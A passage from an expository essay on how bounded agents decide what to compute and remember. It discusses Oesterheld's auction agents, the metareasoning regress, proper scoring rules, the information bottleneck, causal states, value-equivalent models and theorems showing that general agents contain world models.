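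Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, and otherwise pays 0. The agent cannot predict these digits better than chance. A hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.6 loses an average of 0.1 each time it wins the auction, so its account runs down. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 gains an average of 0.01, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. In the long run, the agent almost always takes the bet when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and refuses it when the payment is above 0.5.

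The agent then bets as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each digit being 1, but the auction contains only choices, rewards and estimates of reward. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader's profit depends on which statements are true. In the auction, a hypothesis is tested only if it predicts more reward than the agent expects. If one option gives a reward of 1/3 and another gives 2/3, the agent never needs to test a hypothesis that recommends the worse option and correctly predicts 1/3. An agent's values can thus determine which hypotheses it tests. This doesn't rule out the agent also having ordinary beliefs, and Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with some randomisation could be used to build an agent that meets their standard.

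They prove that if a fast program can always identify an option that guarantees at least some reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. A similar result holds for options whose payoffs are random, or that no fast program can distinguish from random. These guarantees have several limits:

- They apply only in the long run and don't say how soon the agent will do well.
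- They concern the reward from the current decision, not its effects on later ones.
- An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit generally needs slightly more time than that itself.

In a forum post, Jesse Clifton and a co-author doubt that convergence, or other notions of "good performance", can give a bounded agent much guidance on their own. A guarantee about the infinite future, such as logical induction's, is compatible with any behaviour before a deadline. Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar limit. They write that a theory explaining how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any problem "cannot exist".

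### Deciding how to decide

Estimating the value of a computation itself takes computation, the difficulty Cherniak raised about choosing what to reason about. An agent could first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, but this would require another estimate, and so on. Lipman puts this regress objection as a challenge to anyone who assumes that a bounded agent uses the best decision procedure: if the agent cannot find the best action, why should it be able to find the best procedure?

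One of his examples offers an agent a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that the number is prime would value a test for primality at $50. But if the number was picked at random, the chance that it is prime is only about 1 in 1,150, and an agent that works this out will value the test at about nine cents. An agent that skips this preliminary thought could pay hundreds of times too much for the test, and it cannot know beforehand which preliminary thoughts will matter this much.

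Choosing what to deliberate about is also computationally hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved this for three settings that most real systems of this kind would have to handle.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes two general strategies for answering the objection. One weakens the standard of rationality, and the other judges an action by the deliberation that produced it. More specific replies combine these strategies in different ways.

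**Fixed policies.** An agent can follow a rule for when to think without evaluating the rule each time. Suppose it must choose between an option of known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces its payoff by 0.01. A bound that Hay and colleagues prove implies that the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. A table of what to do after each combination of successes and failures therefore needs only 276 entries, and the agent can look up its next step with almost no computation. However, the agent does not work out what is best in each case. The table also takes up memory, and it is right only for the payoffs and starting beliefs used to compute it.

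**Learned estimates.** An agent can use experience to estimate which computations tend to be worthwhile. Leaving aside the resources that thinking uses, the value of starting to think lies between the value of a single computation and the value of perfect information. In the example with two plans, it is 0.05, between limits of 0.028 and 0.083. The agent can learn from practice where in this range the value usually falls. This stops the regress because the agent no longer tries to get every choice right. It will sometimes misjudge, especially in unfamiliar problems, and it must use some of its resources for learning.

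**Selection by an outside designer.** Russell and Subramanian move the optimisation from the agent to whoever designs it. The agent runs its program without having to prove that the program is best. Lipman's reply also gives the work to someone other than the agent. He starts with the agent's possible actions, adds every way it could investigate them, then every way it could investigate those investigations, and so on. He proves that this process eventually stops adding options, though possibly only after continuing beyond any ordinary infinite sequence. A modeller can then assume that the agent picks whichever of the resulting options seems best to it. The agent doesn't go through the sequence itself, and its choice may still be poor.

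It is unclear what following a decision theory would involve for an agent that cannot carry out the calculations the theory requires. Abram Demski raised this question in a 2020 post, *What does it mean to apply decision theory?*. In a later essay, *coherent care*, he distinguishes two ways to judge a decision procedure. We can judge it as advice, by whether it recommends the right act to an agent with given beliefs and options, or as a design, by whether it does well when someone puts it into a problem and lets it run. The essay is mainly about other puzzles in decision theory, but the distinction helps with the regress. "Do the most valuable computation" is poor advice for an agent that can't identify that computation, but a designer can compare programs by their results without requiring any of them to follow that advice.

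The design view has problems of its own. Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a procedure for failing when its beliefs misdescribe the problem, but he acknowledges that real agents can be badly mistaken, so he would supplement the view with guarantees about learning. A human designer is also a bounded agent and faces the same regress when choosing a program. The designer may also choose a program for their own purposes. Natural selection avoids the regress because it doesn't calculate anything in advance, but it only compares the variants that happen to arise, and it favours those that reproduce. Selection from outside can therefore explain how an agent comes to think about useful things without an infinite regress, but those things will be useful by the agent's own values only if those values match what the designer or natural selection favoured.

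## Could the agent simply keep whatever makes its beliefs most accurate?

An agent with too little memory to keep everything could perhaps choose what to keep without consulting its wants. It could keep whatever will make its beliefs most accurate, or whatever best predicts what it will observe. The guard robot and the plant robot would then keep the same things if they had the same evidence. This is a more serious alternative to using the agent's own values than keeping recent items or choosing at random, because we already expect beliefs to be accurate.

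The philosopher James Joyce's view of accuracy suits this proposal. *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning* reports that he thinks purely epistemic arguments, which do not depend on any agent's preferences or interests, justify the constraints on how to measure accuracy.

### How to score a belief

A scoring rule gives a credence a penalty for its distance from the truth. Let $x$ be the credence in a proposition, and let $i$ be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is

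$$(i - x)^2.$$

The logarithmic score for a credence $x$ in a proposition is $-\log_2 x$ if the proposition is true and $-\log_2(1-x)$ if it is false. A robot with a credence of 0.8 that the door is locked has a Brier penalty of 0.04 if the door is locked and 0.64 if it is not, so its expected penalty is 0.16.

A scoring rule is proper if an agent never expects to reduce its penalty by swapping its credence for another, and strictly proper if it expects every swap to increase the penalty. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The plain distance between $i$ and $x$ is not proper. By that measure the robot expects a penalty of 0.32, which it could reduce to 0.2 by becoming certain that the door is locked. *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives another example. Someone will draw one ball from an urn containing a red, a green and a blue ball.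 By plain distance, an agent with a credence of 0 in each colour is more accurate than one with a credence of 1/3 in each, whichever ball comes out.

The agent can choose what to store by working out the average penalty it would have tomorrow with each possible memory and picking the memory that gives the lowest average. With the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for a question is the uncertainty that remains about it, in bits, so the agent keeps the memory that contains the most information about its questions.

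### A likely fact and an uncertain one

In the earlier example, the two fair bits contained the same amount of information, so storing either would have made the agent's beliefs equally accurate. Suppose instead that X is true with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.5, independently. The agent learns both today but can store only one bit until tomorrow, when it earns 10 for a correct guess about X and 1 for a correct guess about Y.

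| What the agent keeps | Information kept (bits) | Expected Brier penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.47 | 0.25 | **10.5** |
| Y | **1** | **0.09** | 10 |

Both scores are better if the agent keeps Y, because without a record it is more uncertain about Y than about X. But if it keeps Y, it will guess that X is true and be wrong 10% of the time, which loses it 1 point on average. If it keeps X, it will be wrong about Y half the time, which loses it only 0.5 points on average.

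In general, if a correct guess is worth $a$ for X and $b$ for Y, keeping X saves $0.1a$ and keeping Y saves $0.5b$. X is therefore the better one to keep when $a$ is more than five times $b$. An agent that selects by accuracy keeps Y regardless, so it loses nothing below that ratio but loses $0.1a - 0.5b$ above it. That loss is 0.5 in the example, and would be 9.5 if a correct guess about X were worth 100.

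Rare events are especially likely to cause such losses, because a record of whether one happened contains little information on average. If a gas leak has a 2% probability, the record contains an average of 0.14 bits, about a seventh as much as a record of a coin toss. This figure doesn't depend on how much damage an unnoticed leak would do.

### Every proper score corresponds to a set of decisions

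A theorem about scoring rules makes it harder to defend selection by accuracy on the grounds that the payoffs of 10 and 1 are peculiar to one agent while accuracy is the same for everyone. Schervish proved a general form of the theorem in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the original version to 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues.

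Levinstein explains the theorem with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4, so her credence affects her payoff only through whether it is above 0.4. The wrong choice loses her 3 more than the right one if it rains, and 2 more if it stays dry.

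Any choice of this kind has a threshold $q$ and stakes $W$. Failing to act when the proposition is true loses $(1-q)W$, and acting when it is false loses $qW$. Alice's choice has $q = 0.4$ and $W = 5$.

Now suppose Alice doesn't know which choice she will face. Let $m(q)$ be the probability density of a choice with threshold $q$, multiplied by the average stakes of such choices. Her expected loss from having credence $x$ is then

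$$g_1(x) = \int_x^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq \quad \text{if the proposition is true,}$$

$$g_0(x) = \int_0^x q\,m(q)\,dq \quad \text{if it is false.}$$

Schervish's theorem implies that these two functions always form a proper scoring rule. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule has this form for some weighting $m$. Setting $m(q) = 2$ for all thresholds gives the Brier score. Making $m(q)$ proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$ gives the logarithmic score, which puts much more weight on choices that require near-certainty. Putting all the weight at $q = 0.5$ gives the payoff for a simple guess, as in the two-fact example.

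Conversely, *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper score by finding the act that would be best given the agent's stated beliefs and scoring the agent by the loss from that act. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every source of information has the same value under such a score as in the original decision problem. So requiring some proper score does not rule out any agent's payoffs.

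Levinstein concludes that an agent should choose its scoring rule according to the decisions it expects to face, and that the right rule usually differs from one proposition to another. For rain, most decisions depend on whether the agent's credence is above or below roughly 50%. For a house fire, the difference between 1% and 0.01% affects how much insurance to buy, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect.

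The choice of scoring rule can change which evidence is worth having. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team will win. She could find out who is pitching, which would move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or consult a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the winner and otherwise provides no information. The first option is better by the Brier score, with an expected penalty of 0.1875 against 0.2. The second is slightly better by the logarithmic score, with an expected penalty of 0.80 bits against 0.81. The difference makes sense if Alice must be 90% confident to act, since knowing the pitcher would never make her that confident. The same comparison applies if Alice has both pieces of information and room to store only one.

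An agent that selects by accuracy therefore needs a reason to use one score rather than another. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scores often rank forecasts differently, with no obvious reason to prefer a particular strictly proper one. Philosophers have proposed reasons that don't mention decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, two such proposals lead to the Brier score alone, while another allows a whole class of scores. A measure can also favour some decisions without anyone intending it. One example is AUC, a popular measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated classifier, AUC weights different errors in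 a particular and undesirable way.

Joyce could accept Schervish's theorem and still hold that the Brier score is correct for epistemic reasons, because the theorem does not prove that accuracy is really about payoffs. But an agent that uses the Brier score keeps exactly what it would keep if it expected its decisions to have evenly spread thresholds and equal stakes. If its actual decisions are different, it may keep the wrong things.

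Giving more weight to important propositions doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a correct guess pays 4 for X and 1 for Y, and the agent multiplies its penalties for X by 4. Both scores then favor keeping X. For example, keeping X reduces the weighted Brier penalty by 0.36, while keeping Y reduces it by 0.25. But keeping X saves only 0.4 in payoffs, while keeping Y saves 0.5. To select the more profitable memory, the agent has to match both the weights and the shape of the score to its decisions.

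Using a single score for all decisions does save effort. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study an agent that doesn't know how reliable its data are. They note that reinterpreting the data for every task may take too much effort, so their agent forms one "general-purpose" belief, which minimises its worst-case distance from the belief it would have if it knew the reliability. For example, suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and sees one signal that could be anywhere from 50% to 100% reliable. If it measures distance by squared error, it should move to 0.75. Using one belief for every task helps a bounded agent because calculating payoffs also takes time. The general-purpose belief still depends on the score, though, and squared error gives equal weight to every threshold.

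### What counts as one proposition

An agent with many beliefs also has to combine their penalties. Levinstein would give more weight to a belief about rain than to one about whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand, because people are much more likely to act on the belief about rain. Equal weights may not be neutral either, since they depend on how the agent counts propositions.

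Let X be "the front door is locked" and Y "the back door is locked", with the same probabilities as before. A third proposition, "the doors match", is true if both are locked or both are unlocked. It has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of X. Anyone who knows whether the front door is locked and whether the doors match can work out whether the back door is locked. The agent can therefore describe its situation equally well with X and Y or with X and "the doors match".

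If the agent scores X and Y equally, it should keep Y, which gives a total Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for keeping the match. If it scores X and the match equally, these figures swap and it should keep the match. The evidence and the number of propositions are the same in both cases.

The agent could avoid this choice by scoring every proposition it can express. The two doors have four possible combinations of states, which make 16 propositions. For equal weights, the total expected Brier penalty is proportional to the average of

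$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the agent's credence in combination $j$ tomorrow. This is 0.18 if it keeps either Y or the match, and 0.5 if it keeps X.

But the result depends on how finely the agent describes the doors. Suppose it divides the case where the front door is locked into ten equally likely cases, one for each angle at which the key may have come to rest in that door. There are now 22 combinations instead of four. The average becomes 0.909 if the agent keeps Y and 0.905 if it keeps X, so it should now keep X, although only its description of the locked front door has changed. Levinstein acknowledges a similar problem, raised by a referee. Whether taking an umbrella counts as a bet on rain or on heavy rain depends on which kinds of weather Alice distinguishes. He has no general solution, but leans towards using the finest description the agent can manage.

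The logarithmic score avoids this difficulty if the agent applies it to the whole situation at once. A record of Y then contains 1 bit and a record of X 0.47 bits, however many key angles the agent distinguishes. But if the situation includes camera static, a record of one randomly black or white pixel of that static also contains 1 bit about the situation. An agent that kept as much information as possible about everything it had seen could fill its memory with static.

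### Memory defined by prediction

To exclude static, an agent can keep only what helps it predict something else. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, developed this idea because they thought that the problem of extracting a relevant summary is "not well posed without a suitable definition of relevance". Let $S$ be what the agent saw, $Z$ what it remembers and $W$ the variable it should be able to predict. The information bottleneck is the memory that minimises

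$$I(S;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;W).$$

The first term is the number of bits the memory contains about what the agent saw, and $I(Z;W)$ is the number it contains about $W$. A larger $\beta$ gives prediction more weight relative to compression.

In this method, the loss from remembering $z$ in place of $s$ follows from the probabilities and measures how much worse $z$ is than $s$ for predicting $W$. The agent doesn't need to supply a loss for each possible error, which the rate-distortion function requires. If static is useless for predicting $W$, forgetting it involves no loss.

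Somebody still has to choose $W$. In an example from Tishby and colleagues, a speech recording should keep the words if $W$ is a transcript, and the qualities of the voice if $W$ is the speaker's identity. The agent in the two-fact example should keep X if $W$ is the state of the front door, and Y or the match if $W$ is the state of both.

The method also requires choosing a value of $\beta$. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, call this choice ad hoc and suggest that whether it is acceptable depends on the goal. Choosing $\beta$ is less of a problem for an agent with a fixed memory, because the number of memory states limits how much information the memory can contain (*The deterministic information bottleneck*, 2016). Such an agent can keep as much information about $W$ as will fit.

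Perhaps the agent can avoid choosing $W$ by trying to predict everything it will observe. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, wanted a way of sorting histories that comes from the process itself. They contrast this with an imaginary encyclopedia in an essay by Jorge Luis Borges, which divides animals into such groups as those belonging to the Emperor and those that have just broken a vase. Their method puts two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same group exactly when

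$$P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

for every possible future. They call these groups causal states.

For instance, suppose a lamp never flashes twice in a row, but otherwise has a 50% chance of flashing at each step. All histories that end in a flash are equivalent, and so are all those that end in darkness. The lamp therefore has two causal states, and an agent needs to remember only whether the lamp has just flashed. A series of fair coin tosses has only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

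Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, among all ways of sorting histories that predict as well as the complete past, causal states require the least memory on average. Any other sorting that predicts as well with as little memory is essentially the same sorting with different labels. The posterior over hidden states, discussed earlier for unlimited agents, also lets an agent safely forget its evidence, but causal states go further by removing distinctions that make no difference to future observations. They also exclude random static without reference to the agent's goals.

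Causal states must preserve all predictive information, and a process may have infinitely many of them. A bounded agent with fewer memory states than causal states has to merge some, and the definition does not specify which. The best choice depends partly on how far ahead the agent wants to predict. If two histories lead to the same predictions for the next ten steps and differ only after that, merging them is harmless for an agent that never needs to look further ahead. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe causal states as optimal for "the hardest job", predicting futures of every length. They also acknowledge that for some other tasks the best rule of behaviour does not use causal states at all.

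An agent that can act must also decide which actions its predictions should cover. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with one hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of the bit. A model that predicts the results of every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because the agent might leave the bit unchanged for any number of steps while readings accumulate. If the agent's policy never leaves the bit unchanged more than twice in a row, a finite model is enough to predict what will happen under that policy. An agent's policy normally depends on its aims, so if it chooses the smaller model, those aims affect what it remembers, even though the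 model is only for prediction.

### Consistent but sometimes costly

An agent can make all of these choices without consulting its payoffs. A designer could fix a scoring rule, a list of propositions and a horizon by convention, and install the same rule in the guard robot and the plant robot. The rule would be consistent and would select the same memory for both robots whenever they had the same evidence. The argument for values therefore shows that an agent may earn less by selecting this way, as when the agent in the two-fact example earns 10 instead of 10.5, but not that value-free selection is impossible or contradictory. Someone who thinks that beliefs should aim only at accuracy can accept that loss.

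The loss may disappear if the agent values accuracy for its own sake, because a rule that maximises accuracy may then be the best rule for it. But most agents that care about accuracy care more about some questions than others. An astronomer who wants the truth about distant galaxies for its own sake would still be dissatisfied with a memory that gave equal weight to facts about grains of sand in the Sahara.

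## Does an agent with many possible goals need a value-free model?

When the agent in the two-fact example stores its one bit, it knows that a correct guess about X will be worth 10 and one about Y will be worth 1. But many agents must choose what to remember before they know what they will need it for. A household robot may get new instructions every morning, and a student may not yet have chosen a career. Someone who wants beliefs to be value-free can reply that such an agent should model the world itself, and use its goals only to decide what to do with the model.

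We can test this reply by changing the example. X is still true with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.5, but now a correct guess is worth 10 for one fact and 1 for the other. Each fact is equally likely to be the one worth 10, and the agent learns which it is only after storing its bit. A correct guess about either fact is therefore worth 5.5 on average. Keeping X raises the chance of guessing X correctly by 0.1, for an expected gain of 0.55, while keeping Y raises the chance of guessing Y correctly by 0.5, for an expected gain of 2.75. The agent should keep Y, as it would if it chose by the accuracy scores.

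The agent loses little here by not knowing its goal in advance. It averages 10.45 by always keeping Y, compared with 10.7 if it could find out its goal first and 8.25 if it always kept X. Even if it has some idea of its goal, it should keep Y unless it is more than about 91% confident that X will be the fact worth 10.

The payoffs still enter this calculation, but they don't change the ranking because both facts have the same average payoff. As before, the agent should keep X only if X's payoff is more than five times Y's, but now both payoffs are averages. A robot that doesn't know tomorrow's instructions may still know that questions about fire usually matter more than questions about cushions.

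### Models that support the same plans

How accurate a model has to be depends on what the agent will calculate with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan with Bellman updates. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $v$ any function that gives each state a number. The update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = E\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big],$$

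where $A$ is the action that the policy chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $S'$ is the next state. In words, the new number for a state is the reward the agent expects now, plus the average of the old numbers for the states that may come next, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent repeats the update often enough, the numbers approach the policy's true long-run value from each state.

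Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with these policies and functions can use either model and get the same results.

Suppose the plant robot's model has room to predict only whether the soil will be wet tomorrow or which of two cushions the cat will sleep on, but not both. The soil will be wet with probability 0.9 if the robot waters it and 0.1 if it doesn't, and the cat swaps cushions every day. The robot has watered the plant on half the days so far.

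Engineers often fit models by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the observed data most probable. This selects the cat model because predicting the cat removes 1 bit of uncertainty about tomorrow, while predicting the soil removes only 0.53 bits. But the cat model treats the soil as a coin toss whatever the robot does, so it gives the robot no reason to water the plant. If the robot's rewards depend only on the soil, it can plan with functions that depend only on the soil, and the soil model is value equivalent to the true model for those functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when the agent can represent one.

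If the robot may also have to find the cat, it needs functions that depend on the cushion too. Only a model of both the soil and the cat is then value equivalent to the true one, and the robot has no room for such a model. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains, so an agent that cannot represent it has no equivalent model to use.

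In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free entries. For one function that assigns a number to each state, a model can produce the same updates as the true table if it gets 100 averages right, one for each state and action. Twenty functions are enough to determine the whole table if none is a weighted sum of the others. The model must then be accurate because the functions differ. If the only function gives every state the same number, every model of the transitions produces the same updates, even if the agent considers every possible policy.

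Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood on three standard test problems: moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity, let each agent learn from random actions, and then tested the policy it had planned. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was very limited. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) attributes this advantage to ignoring parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

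### When no equivalent model fits

An agent may have too little capacity for any value-equivalent model, even for a single task. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, propose that such an agent should aim to learn a simplified environment. They measure the loss from using a model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ in place of the true environment $\mathcal{M}$ by the largest squared error in any Bellman update:

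$$d(\mathcal{M}, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = \max_{\pi,\,v,\,s} \big(\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) - \widehat{\mathcal{T}}_\pi[v](s)\big)^2.$$

The maximum covers only the policies and functions that the agent plans with. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments. It then tries to learn the simplified environment that carries the least information about the true one while keeping the expected loss below a chosen limit. This is a rate-distortion problem with this loss as the distortion.

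The agent then learns in episodes:

1. It computes the target from its current beliefs.
2. It draws one possible environment at random from those beliefs and simplifies it in the way the target prescribes.
3. It follows the best policy for the simplified environment.
4. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule on what it observed.

An older algorithm, posterior sampling, leaves out the simplification and always plans for the full environment that it drew.

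Suppose the agent can acquire and retain only an amount $R$ of information. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, its expected shortfall compared with the best policy for the true environment is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K R} + 2KH\sqrt{D(R)}.$$

Here $D(R)$ is the smallest expected loss that a target can have at that capacity, given the agent's initial beliefs. $\bar{\Gamma}$ is a limit on how much reward the agent sacrifices for the information it gains in an episode. Dividing the bound by $K$ gives the average shortfall per episode. The part due to learning shrinks towards zero over more episodes, but $2H\sqrt{D(R)}$ remains because the agent is learning about a simplified world. More capacity reduces this remaining term but slows learning. An agent with four times the capacity needs four times as many episodes to reduce the learning part to the same level.

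Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a finite $\bar{\Gamma}$ exists and leave the proof to future work. The algorithm also isn't bound by the agent's limit, because it computes each target from complete beliefs about the environment, which may take far more than $R$ to store. It shows more about what a limited agent should try to learn than about how the agent could learn it.

Arumugam and Van Roy give the example of an environment with many levels of detail. Every action affects all the levels at once, and the $n$th level gives a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. An agent using posterior sampling tries to learn every level, however small the reward, but an agent with limited capacity should learn the first few and ignore the rest. Arumugam and Van Roy call the contribution of the remaining levels negligible, which is true of each level separately but not of all of them together. With a thousand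 levels, the first hundred account for about 69% of the maximum reward, and with a million levels for only 36%. If the $n$th level gave at most $1/n^2$, the first ten would account for at least 94% however many there were. Whether an agent can do well with a coarse model therefore depends on how quickly the maximum reward per level falls as the detail becomes finer.

Arumugam and Van Roy also prove that considering fewer policies and functions never increases the information needed for a given loss. When they change the loss to compare only the values of actions under the best policy, their bound for exact learning grows with the square root of the number of states rather than the number itself. An agent that has to prepare for many uses of its model gives up these reductions.

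### Results that favour an accurate model

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved a theorem much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which suggests that agents need accurate models whatever their goals. A regulator is anything that controls something else, such as a thermostat. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that the theorem describes regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible without unnecessary randomness. It establishes only that the system's state determines such a regulator's output. A regulator that copies its input counts as a "model" in this sense, and so does one that always does the same thing.

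Wentworth's replacement adds memory. An agent receives data $S$ about a system, keeps a memory $Z$ of that data, and later receives more information, which determines the decision problem, or "game", it faces. Suppose that whenever two values of $S$ lead to different posteriors about the system, at least one possible game requires different play for each. Then the smallest memory that allows the best play in every game corresponds exactly to the posterior.

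The proof has two halves. If two values of $S$ lead to the same posterior, the same play is best in every game, so the smallest memory doesn't distinguish them. If they lead to different posteriors, some game requires different play, so the memory must distinguish them.

After eleven tests of the door, the robot could have any of twelve credences. How many of these its memory must distinguish depends on which games it may face. If it will only ever choose between two acts, and should switch at a credence of 0.5, it needs two memory states. If it may also face choices with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, it needs four. With two-act choices, it needs all twelve only if some threshold falls between each neighbouring pair of credences, which takes eleven different thresholds. A single game with more than two acts can also require all twelve. For example, if a game uses the Brier score to reward the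 robot for reporting its credence, the best report is different for each of the twelve.

Later versions change other assumptions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to depend on chance as well as on the regulator's choice and the state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial-life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their version of the theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent, which is a weaker claim than saying that the agent stores a model.

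#### One goal in a changing world

An agent whose goal never changes may still need a detailed model if its surroundings change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that has one utility function and must adapt immediately to changes in its environment. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment, and must work out how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms without experimenting.

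They prove that, in almost every such problem, anyone who knows the agent's utility function and its best decision under every change can reconstruct the causes of its utility and how they affect one another. The proof relies on finding changes at which the best decision switches.

For instance, suppose the guard robot loses 1 by calling a watchman and 10 by failing to call him when the door is unlocked. It should call if the probability that the door is unlocked is above 0.1. Now tell the robot that a caretaker will lock the door with probability $q$, which reduces the probability that it is unlocked from $p$ to $(1-q)p$. If the robot stops calling once $q$ exceeds 0.5, then $p$ must be 0.2. Similar tests on other things that affect the door, such as whether anyone is at home, reveal how they affect it. If the robot's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is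 slightly wrong and may miss weak causes.

The theorem requires the agent to adapt to a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this assumption.

The reconstructed model contains only things that affect the agent's utility. If the soil has no effect on burglaries, the guard robot can adapt perfectly without knowing about the soil, while the plant robot may not need to know who is at home. Two robust agents with different values may therefore need accurate models of different parts of the same building. But each agent's model would also work for other goals within its part. Richens and Everitt prove that a complete causal model is enough to find the best decision for any utility function that depends on the model's variables.

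#### Many goals in one world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

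Such an agent's behaviour determines an estimate of every transition probability in its environment. If the true probability is $P$, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof relies on which alternative the agent pursues when given an either-or goal. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes lights a lamp. The agent must pull the lever 100 times and have the lamp light either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and each alternative requires a different first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely alternative. If it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 30, the lamp must light about 30% of the time. The agent's behavior contains this information whether or not anything inside the agent looks like a model.

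Suppose the agent handles goals of up to 101 steps and does at least 90% as well as possible. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error in the model's estimate is then at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, it is at most 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the rare event as impossible and still be competent. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need only fairly sparse models of the more common transitions. Such a model may be dangerous for an agent that has to avoid gas leaks, because the theorem's measure of competence is based only on how often the agent achieves its goals, not on how much it loses when it fails.

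An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action needs no model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that acts perfectly for all such goals, but nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's definition of competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof uses only about as many goals as the maximum number of steps, so an agent that performs well on a fairly small set of suitable goals may have learned enough to pursue any other goal.

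The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of that state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) examines what an agent must represent to decide well under uncertainty.

#### Perception that serves several goals

Earlier evolutionary simulations suggested that natural selection favours perceiving how useful things are over perceiving what they are like. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, object that these simulations gave the animal only one goal. A person may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon another, and the stick looks much the same both times. In their own simulations, the difference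 between perception tuned to usefulness and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

The two random bits from the earlier examples show why this happens. Agent C needs to know whether both bits are 1, and agent D needs to know whether they are equal. One memory can serve both goals perfectly with three states: both bits are 1, both are 0, or they differ. If we add a goal E, which gives a reward of 1 for correctly reporting X, the memory must also distinguish the two ways the bits can differ, so it needs four states and records everything. Three yes-or-no goals are therefore enough to make the best memory complete, although none of them requires a complete memory alone.

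#### Shared summaries

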